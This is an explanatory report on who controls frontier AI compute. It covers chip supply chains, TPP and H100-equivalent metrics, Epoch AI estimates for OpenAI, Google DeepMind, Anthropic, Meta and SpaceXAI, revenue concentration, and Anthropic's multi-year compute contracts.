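# Who gets the computing power for frontier AI: concentration among developers, US chip controls on China, and Chinese chip production

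## What is AI compute, and how is it counted?

Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI models. It comes mainly from specialised chips, with thousands working together in data centres. For several years, buyers have wanted more of these chips than the industry could make, and a few American companies hold a large share of them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, where companies such as Huawei design their own.

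AI chips are the most important physical input to AI, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a primer from the research group Epoch AI. Frontier developers, the organisations that build AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, need most of these chips. There is no fixed list of frontier developers, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks five American ones: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Several developers say their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work.

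### The chip and its makers

An AI chip does a huge number of simple calculations at once, mostly multiplications and additions. The logic die, a piece of silicon dense with transistors, does this arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies beside the logic die, stores the data and moves it to and from the logic die. If data arrives too slowly, the arithmetic units are idle. Both parts sit on an interposer, usually made of silicon, whose copper wiring provides thousands of connections between them. Joining these parts into one device is called packaging.

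Packaging matters because a single logic die can't be larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power put several dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, according to an Epoch AI report on Huawei, joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. The other main way to make a chip faster is to use a newer process node (a manufacturing generation, such as 7 nm or 3 nm), which fits more transistors in the same area.

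No company does all of this alone. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design AI chips and send the designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. The four American companies nearly always use TSMC in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the HBM and ship it to TSMC for packaging. TSMC and the memory makers rely on ASML in the Netherlands, the only producer of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these firms expands. US controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it depends on a separate Chinese supply chain, with SMIC as its foundry. A shortage of HBM limits that chain's output.

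The finished chips go to companies that run data centres. According to Epoch AI's account of chip ownership, the largest of these, known as hyperscalers, are Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Google and Amazon also design chips that they use in their own data centres.

Chips are also only part of the cost of a data centre. Epoch AI put the cost of producing the chips of four large designers at roughly $53 billion in 2025, counting logic dies, packaging, HBM and smaller parts such as circuit boards. That sum leaves out the networking equipment, ordinary processors, cooling, power supply and buildings that the chips need to run.

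### Experiments, final training runs and inference

Developers use compute in three ways. They run experiments to find out which ideas work, often at small scale and often on models they never release. They then do a final training run to produce the model they release. Finally, they run the trained model to answer users, which is called inference.

Public discussion tends to focus on the final training run, which can be a small share of what a developer spends on compute for research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu compared three companies for which they could estimate both the cost of final runs and total R&D compute spending. They put the final runs at 9.6 percent of the total for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent for the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, which is also Chinese.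 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute, and MiniMax spent $141 million. A headline training cost that covers only the final run can therefore leave out about nine-tenths of the developer's R&D compute spending.

The percentages come from only three companies, and they measure spending rather than calculations. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so the final run's share of the calculations is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending.

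Inference is also a large use of compute. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share the year before. Training and inference are sometimes hard to separate, because a developer may run one model to write training data for another, and reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, consists largely of running the model. The categories describe the purpose of the work, and the chips may do much the same thing in each.

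### Owning, renting and using

The company that owns a chip is often not the company that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware behind their models and rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use chips owned by their parent companies, which also need chips for advertising and, in Google's case, for outside customers. A chip that Anthropic rents from Google is listed under Google in a table of owners and under Anthropic in a table of users, so adding the two tables together counts it twice.

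Businesses can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the clouds of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and it is debatable whether the chips that serve those customers count as the developer's compute or the cloud company's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) follows the companies' own accounts. Anthropic pays for the chips and books all the revenue, so they count as Anthropic's. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20 percent of the revenue from such products and did not pay for the compute, so its total excludes those chips. Including or excluding such chips can change a developer's total by 10 to 25 percent.

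Renting also allows remote access, which generally means using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving the chips themselves, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese developer can therefore use chips that never enter China, a practice that US rules have only recently begun to limit.

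### TPP and H100-equivalents

Counting chips is a poor way to measure compute. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and its H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, but the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. One H100 therefore does roughly as much computation as a hundred P100s, so any total that mixes chip generations needs a common unit.

US export rules use total processing performance (TPP). The formula, as Epoch AI gives it, is the chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the bit width of the numbers it works on. Bit width is the number of binary digits that the chip spends on each number, and the rules count operations in trillions per second. The multiplication is there for a reason. A chip that works with numbers half as long can usually do about twice as many operations, so speed alone would make the same chip look better or worse depending on the format. The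 H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

With 16-bit numbers it manages about 989 trillion, and 989 × 16 gives 15,824, practically the same score. The usual round figure is 16,000.

For a group of chips, the TPP scores simply add up. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued a rule on remote access in November 2026 that turns on an aggregate of 12,000,000 TPP, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports. That number means little until one divides it by the score of a familiar chip:

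12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

Researchers more often do this division at the outset and state everything in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100 chips with the same peak arithmetic performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, takes each chip's peak 8-bit speed, divides it by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Huawei's Ascend 950DT goes the other way. It does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and

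1,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.5 H100e.

Two of Huawei's chips count as one H100, so a million of them count as half a million H100e. Using TPP gives the same ratio, since the Huawei chip scores 1,000 × 8 = 8,000, half of the H100's score. The two measures can differ for some chips, but the choice between them usually matters little.

### Stock and flow

The stock of compute is the total in place on a given date. The flow is the amount chipmakers add over a period, usually a quarter or a year. A country or company can have a large stock and a small flow, or the reverse, and people arguing about who is ahead often confuse the two.

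Epoch AI calculates its stock figures by adding up quarterly sales, which makes them approximate in two ways. They count a chip once the maker has delivered it, although a data centre may need anything from half a quarter to two quarters to bring it online. They also include chips that owners have since retired. Including retired chips probably causes only a small error, because recent sales are much larger than old ones. The computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* page describes as a doubling every nine months. If sales had always grown at that rate, the latest two years would account for about 84 percent of all the compute ever sold.

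Growth this fast also means that a fixed stock of chips quickly becomes a smaller share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the world's stock, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), tripled during 2025. If a company kept all its chips but bought none that year, its share would have fallen to a third of what it was.

Nearly all such figures are estimates. Chip companies do not consistently publish sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue, reported prices, analysts' notes and press reports. In most of its 90 percent intervals, the upper bound is roughly twice the lower. It is most confident in its numbers for Nvidia, which has disclosed shipments of its recent chip generations, and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips.

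A developer may own no chips, so estimating the compute it uses requires different methods. One method starts from electricity. An H100 accounts for about 1,450 watts of a data centre's computing load, including its share of the server and other equipment, so a megawatt supports roughly 690 H100e. The GB200, a Blackwell chip, accounts for about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt supports about 1,210. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the mix of chips, which the estimator has to guess. Another method divides a developer's spending on cloud services by the going rental price. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the two estimates were within about 6 percent of each other. For the end of 2024, the spending estimate was about a third higher, though the ranges overlapped.

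### What the H100e count leaves out

H100e measures a chip's peak arithmetic performance on paper and doesn't account for memory. Nvidia's H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same processing performance, so each counts as one H100e, as the think tank IFP notes in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic die, and so the same H100e, but one moves data to and from memory at 1.6 terabytes per second and the other at 4. This difference hardly matters while a model is reading a user's prompt, which is mostly arithmetic. It matters a great deal while the model is writing its answer, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory over and over. When US regulators eased their licensing policy for some chips in January, they set a limit on memory bandwidth as well as on TPP (BIS 2026).

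H100e also leaves out networking and software, which can cause errors in opposite directions. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, which spend part of their time waiting for results from one another. Huawei has an advantage in networking because it links 384 of its chips into a single high-speed group, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But Nvidia's software is far more mature than Huawei's and gets more work out of each chip. Epoch AI judges that Huawei's real performance is probably lower than its H100e total suggests.

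Even a well-run cluster reaches only a fraction of its peak speed. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The amount of arithmetic in a training run is

number of chips × peak speed × share of peak reached × time.

Over 90 days of 16-bit arithmetic, the 750 H100s from the earlier conversion would perform about 0.9 × 10²⁴ operations at 15 percent of peak and about 2 × 10²⁴ at 35 percent. Two developers with the same H100e could therefore differ by more than a factor of two in how much training they get done.

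The gap between chips' rated and actual performance has also been changing. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. On that index, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long, many-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured by 8-bit arithmetic, the basis of H100e, grew 2.6-fold.

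## Who uses the world's AI compute?

Ownership is easier to estimate than use because chipmakers and their largest customers publish accounts. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google held the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that (3.1 to 4.5 million) came from TPUs, which Google designs itself, while the other four companies got most of their compute from Nvidia. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world total, about half of Meta's share.

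Hyperscalers divide their chips among cloud customers, their own AI laboratories, and products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not determine which of these gets the most. The mix differs by company. Oracle mostly rents out its chips, while Meta has no cloud business.

### What the five largest developers use

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates for the five American developers it believes have the most compute. The table gives the medians in millions of H100e. The last column shows each December 2025 median as a share of the compute installed worldwide at that date, roughly 16 million H100e.

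| Developer | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | 90 percent interval, Dec 2025 | Share of installed compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| Sum of medians | 1.47 | 6.13 | | 38% |

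The estimate of 16 million H100e in use depends on how long chips take to install. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used about 38 percent of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and the developers' share rises towards half. The share rises slightly less than proportionally because slower installation would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably had less than half of the world's compute.

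The order at the top is uncertain because DeepMind's interval covers the whole of OpenAI's, and DeepMind may well have had more compute. It is clearer that each of the five at least tripled its compute during 2025, and that their combined total grew about fourfold while the world's stock tripled. Their share rose largely because OpenAI and Anthropic had the revenue and funding to buy more.

### How the estimates work

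OpenAI's figure is one of the more reliable ones because the company disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. It is unclear whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only the computing equipment or the whole building, including cooling. Epoch AI's model assigns a 90 percent probability to computing equipment only.

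The main evidence on Anthropic's computing power is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic look small, so Epoch AI allows a wide margin of error. The gap in spending was reportedly bigger, with Anthropic paying $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, about 42 percent of what OpenAI paid. Both ratios could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or if the Google and Amazon chips it rents cost less. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100e, and a second site in Mississippi probably added 200,000. Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, so a total above one million H100e is plausible.

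SpaceXAI's compute is the easiest to count because most of its chips are in two Memphis data centres, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and the company has published how many it has. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 held about 276,000 H100e and the first phase of Colossus 2 held 278,000. Rented capacity added roughly 60,000.

DeepMind and Meta's lab are much harder, because their parent companies don't publish how they divide their chips. The DeepMind estimate starts from the 5 million H100e that Google owned, of which about 3.4 million were probably running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine learning compute goes to Google Cloud. That half includes business customers' use of Gemini, DeepMind's model, and the estimate assigns DeepMind 35 percent of it. DeepMind gets 57 percent of the other half, which also serves search, advertising and Google's other products. The calculation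 is

3.42 million × (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million H100e,

which matches the published median apart from rounding. The 35 and the 57 are both partly guesswork. The first could be anywhere from 20 to 61 percent and the second from 40 to 81, and between them they account for most of the width of the interval. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts DeepMind's training and research alone at about 40 percent of all Google's compute. If that is right, adding Gemini's consumer use could easily take DeepMind past half of the total, which is hard to reconcile with what the finance chief said.

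The estimate for Meta has the same weakness. Meta had about 1.7 million H100e of chips running, and the model attributes 52 percent of them to its AI lab, with a range of 33 to 81 percent. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. Later in 2025 it hired heavily for the lab, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, promised "industry-leading levels of compute". Neither statement gives a number. The lab's work is also hard to separate from the core business, since the same research can improve both a chatbot and an advertising system.

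### Who uses the rest

If 16 million H100e were running, about 10 million of them weren't used by the five developers. The same estimates account for part of that 10 million. Google had about 1.8 million running that DeepMind didn't use, though the table already counts some of these because Google rented them to Anthropic. Meta had about 0.8 million that its lab didn't use. Microsoft may have used another 0.4 million or so to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, and OpenAI's total probably leaves these out.

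That leaves roughly 7 million, for which nobody has published a full breakdown. Epoch AI suggests it goes to smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), and AI for images, video, biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI laboratories, whose size is unclear. Long contracts commit much of this compute to other customers, so the leading developers can't simply take it over when they need it, though they can sometimes buy those customers out.

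Comparable H100e totals for all five developers are available only through December 2025, but spending has risen steeply since. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 total. Chips provide more computing power per dollar each year, so Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to more than triple, to above 5 million H100e. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and its compute spending is quadrupling each year, while OpenAI's is tripling. Chip supply has also grown. Broadcom, which sells TPUs to Google, shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100e that quarter, more than DeepMind's estimated total use nine months earlier.

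### Is the field shrinking?

Whether frontier AI is becoming more concentrated among a few developers depends on the measure. The number of developers with very large amounts of compute hasn't fallen, and the number with competitive models depends on how strictly "competitive" is defined. Revenue is the measure that shows concentration, because two companies now collect most of it.

The same five developers were competing at the frontier at the end of 2024 and at the end of 2025, but compute became more unequally divided among them. The smallest had about half as much as the largest in 2024 and about a third as much in 2025. Five is a minimum count, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) omits the leading Chinese laboratories, which it describes as globally competitive. Epoch AI left them out because its researchers know the American industry better.

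SpaceXAI is the member most likely to drop out. Its parent company, SpaceX, uses the Colossus data centres to train and run its own model, Grok. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's share prospectus, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Colossus 1 alone has nearly a quarter as much compute as Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Google then agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to a regulatory filing cited in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). Google will get 110,000 chips, probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100e.

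SpaceX now earns far more from renting computing power to competitors than from Grok. Its AI division had revenue of about $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 830 percent more than a year earlier, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5 percent of SpaceX's total revenue of $14.58 billion, or about $1.7 billion a month. Anthropic's payments could reach $3.1 billion a month from December.

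The New York Times reported in November that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". According to TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*, the same report said internal documents indicated that SpaceXAI used less than half of Colossus's capacity in 2025. The 0.62 million H100e in the table is all the compute SpaceXAI had available, including idle chips, so its actual use was probably well below that.

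Even so, it is too early to drop SpaceXAI from the list. The two Colossus sites held about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. About 1.1 million remained after Colossus 1 went to Anthropic, nearly twice what SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025, although Anthropic may have been using some of that too. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.8 million by early 2027, before subtracting what SpaceX rents out. Musk wrote of the rented capacity that "we might need it back at some point" (*Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble*, The Standard), and the short notice period would allow him to reclaim it. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, suggests that SpaceX built more capacity than Grok's users needed and rented out the surplus while training continued. The prospectus is consistent with this, as it describes the next model, Grok 5, as in training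 at Colossus 2. If OpenAI does pass 5 million H100e, though, SpaceXAI will have a fifth to a third as much at best.

The number of frontier developers, judged by capability, depends on how far behind the best model a developer can be and still qualify. In September 2026, the three highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, were 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A strict count therefore gives two developers. Allowing a gap of a few months adds many more, because the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by only four months since January, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June.

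Developers that fall behind can also return to the frontier. In May 2026 Meta's AI products were still struggling to find users, and Zuckerberg told shareholders that the company might sell cloud services if it had spare capacity. In October Meta released Muse Wonder and claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks. Anyone who had dropped Meta from a count of frontier developers in May would have had reason to add it back by the autumn.

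According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together were bringing in revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Every other company that mainly develops models was below $1 billion a year at last count, including Mistral in France and xAI before SpaceX bought it. This excludes Google and Meta, which earn most of their money from other things.

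The same omission affects a widely repeated figure. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*, citing an analysis by The Information, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took 89 percent of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups. DigitalToday reporter Chi-gyu Hwang points out that the 34 exclude listed companies such as Google and Microsoft. The figure therefore shows that OpenAI and Anthropic are far ahead of other start-ups, but not how they compare with Google, their closest rival in compute.

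In two surveys of business customers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together take about nine-tenths of the spending or more. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a venture capital firm's annual study of corporate AI spending, covers what businesses pay to call models from their own software. In a year, Anthropic's share of that spending rose from 40 to 55 percent and OpenAI's from 27 to 31, bringing their combined share from 67 to 86 percent, while Google's fell from 21 to 9. Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm, surveyed 100 chief information officers and put OpenAI first with 56 percent, as The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reported in January 2026. Those officers expected Anthropic and Google to take 18 percent each during the year. The ranking is doubtful because each firm's survey put a company it invests in first, Anthropic for Menlo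 Ventures and OpenAI for Andreessen Horowitz.

Open-weight models are the main evidence that the market is widening. Their share of the tokens that businesses process (tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write) is rising in every recent count, though the counts disagree about the level:

- Menlo Ventures found a rise from 11 to 19 percent in the year to September 2026.
- A survey of 200 companies by Enterprise Technology Research, which a Bloomberg Opinion column cites, found a rise from 23 percent to more than a third over about the same period.
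- Among customers of the data company Databricks, the share went from 7.3 percent in July to 30.9 percent in November, according to Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*.
- On a service run by the software company Vercel, which passes requests from applications to many different models, it reached 56 percent in August, as TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reported. It had been 11 percent in April by the count in Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026).

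These models earn little, because they are cheap. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Menlo study, gives average prices of about $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19 percent of tokens should bring in

(0.19 × 0.13) ÷ (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 4 percent of spending,

which is the share that Menlo Ventures reports. On Vercel's service too, open-weight models' 56 percent of tokens brought in only 14 percent of spending in August, while Anthropic took 64 percent.

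Open models' share of compute probably lies between their share of spending and their share of tokens. Their tokens are cheaper partly because they usually take less computation to produce, and partly because the prices of closed models include a larger profit for the developer. Chinese models accounted for 89 percent of what American businesses spent on open models, including 61 percent for Kimi, from the Beijing developer Moonshot. Meta's Llama, the most widely used Western open model, had 7 percent.

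## Why do a few developers take a growing share?

A developer with more compute can run more experiments and train larger models. Better models bring in money from customers and investors, and the developer spends much of it on more compute. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel. The cycle runs fastest for the companies with the most paying customers, currently OpenAI and Anthropic.

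### From compute to revenue and back

Progress in AI comes largely from trial and error. Researchers test a change to the training method by training one model with it and another without it, then comparing the two. *My picture of the present in AI* counts compute for experiments as an input to research alongside the researchers' own work. A developer with more chips can test more ideas, and can test them on models closer in size to the finished product, where a trick that worked on a small model may fail. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, told a G20 event in September that finding enough compute was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress", according to Muppidi and Huang of The New York Times.

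Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public, contains the best evidence on how revenue pays for research. In the first half of 2026, customers paid Anthropic $16.3 billion, and serving them cost $2.4 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Marketing and fees to the cloud companies that resell its models cost another $3.2 billion. That left about $10.7 billion, nearly twice the $5.9 billion or more that Anthropic spent on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude. A year earlier, its half-year revenue was $1.2 billion, slightly less than it spent on research compute alone, and investors paid for the research.

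OpenAI's data centre capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, reaching 1.9 gigawatts. Its computing power grew faster, roughly quadrupling each year by Epoch AI's estimate, because newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI forecasts capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If it reaches 12 gigawatts, capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year, a little slower than before.

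A developer needs customers as well as chips to start the loop. SpaceXAI, for example, built some of the largest data centres in the world but now rents much of its capacity to competitors. Google and Meta, though, can pay for chips with advertising revenue whether or not their models sell.

### Research or customers

A developer that is short of chips has to choose between serving paying customers now and building better models. In 2024 OpenAI used the larger share of its compute for research, at a cost of about $5 billion. In 2025 it split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud services that year, which implies about $8 billion for each. Research's share of compute fell, but OpenAI's spending on it rose by more than 50%.

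Anthropic moved the other way. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving paying customers took at most 44 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 percent a year later. Free users took up to another 7 percent in the later period, which leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and internal use. The categories may not match OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts its staff's heavy use of Claude with research in its prospectus. Demand also exceeded Anthropic's chip supply throughout the period, so its serving share would probably have been higher with more chips.

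Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic had bought the capacity 12 to 18 months earlier, so when demand jumped, its revenue rose without an immediate rise in its compute bill. A developer in that position can use two-thirds of its chips for research and still be profitable.

### Do better methods matter more than more chips?

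On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a statement that seems to undercut the first step of the loop. He wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more chips, had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually overestimated how much computation the models took to train.

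The formula for training runs shows how small a part of Anthropic's compute that is. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, and an H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 35 percent of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs

10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 0.35) ≈ 37,000 H100s.

At 15 percent of peak performance, the training run needs about 87,000 H100 equivalents. Anthropic had around 1.19 million at the end of 2025, so such a run would have occupied 3 to 7 percent of its chips for three months. The other chips served customers or ran experiments. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with Anthropic buying so much of it while training fairly small models.

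OpenAI's records are consistent with this pattern up to late 2025. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published scores for how well the company's models predict the next token after pre-training. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar scores, though differences in how models split text into tokens make exact comparison hard. OpenAI's compute rose from about 100,000 H100e to 1.7 million over roughly the same period. Most of the improvement between the two models came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason step by step. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the steep gains of 2026 mainly to long-term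 investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI doing the research.

AI systems now do some of the research, and they need chips too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated Anthropic from the inside and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the speed-up. If that continues, AI systems running on a developer's chips will increasingly do the work that its researchers did.

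Kaplan's statement therefore weakens the version of the loop in which the company with the most chips wins by training the largest model, but not the version in which chips help a company by letting it run more experiments. It also helps explain why the lead in capability is so much smaller than the lead in revenue. Methods spread through publications, staff who change jobs and models that others can study, so a rival can copy a result without paying for all the failed experiments behind it.

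### The cost of staying at the frontier

A model costs the same to develop whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. Anthropic spent about 36 cents of each dollar of revenue on research compute in the first half of 2026. Apart from OpenAI, the other companies that mainly develop models each earn less than $1 billion a year, so matching Anthropic's spending on research compute would cost any of them at least about twelve times its revenue.

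Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says a cutting-edge model costs billions of dollars and only five companies have been able to spend that much. It also says three of the five had little to show for the money in mid-2026. That assessment may have been too early, at least for Meta, which released Muse Wonder in October.

Besides training, the fixed cost includes data centres. The Information reports that Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia, estimated that a gigawatt of data centre capacity could cost as much as $50 billion. The software to run models on different chips is another cost. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and it told investors that the ability to do so "took years and significant investment to build". A customer that can move its work between four kinds of chip can bargain with all four suppliers. Mint quotes Patrick Moorhead,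 an industry analyst, as saying that only the biggest AI companies have the resources to do this, particularly for training.

Building models that trail the frontier costs far less than leading it. MiniMax in China spent less than 3 percent as much on research compute as OpenAI did, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. The high fixed cost of frontier development keeps the number of leaders small, but other developers can still sell models that are nearly as good.

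### The value of getting there first

The largest developers also expect a lead to be worth more in a few years than it is now. Anthropic's core plan is to build AI that does the work of improving its successors, which the company calls "closing the loop". Anthropic argues in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Pachocki expects that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pre-training could arrive as soon as 2027. A developer that believes this has a reason to buy more chips than its present customers justify, because a company short of compute at that moment could fall behind quickly and struggle to catch up.

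Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they would accept limits on the pace of development if other developers did. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a refusal to slow down alone, and OpenAI's proposal also depends on common limits. Until there is an agreement, neither company has much reason to buy less computing power.

The leaders of these developers still weigh the cost of computing power. Fortune (2026) recalled in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in December 2025 that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre, because one makes money and the other loses it. Anthropic was already running out of compute when he said this, and it spent the following year signing contracts for more.

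### Reserving capacity years ahead

Chips, buildings and power connections take a long time to arrange, so most of the capacity a developer will use next year is already under contract. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027.

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 with the total of its compute commitments left blank. An amendment on 2 November put the total at $895.4 billion through 2045, and another on 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The table lists seven of the largest contracts. Its amounts and terms are those Tom's Hardware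 took from the first filing, except for the later Google figure, which comes from Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

| Supplier | Amount ($ billion) | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed TPUs) | about 161.2, before interest | five-year leases | Only on default |
| Google | at least 121.3 | to July 2033 | Only on a serious breach by Google |
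| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | into 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | to April 2036 | Only on a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | to May 2033 | On a serious breach or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | up to 44.6 | into 2033 | On missed delivery or a serious breach |
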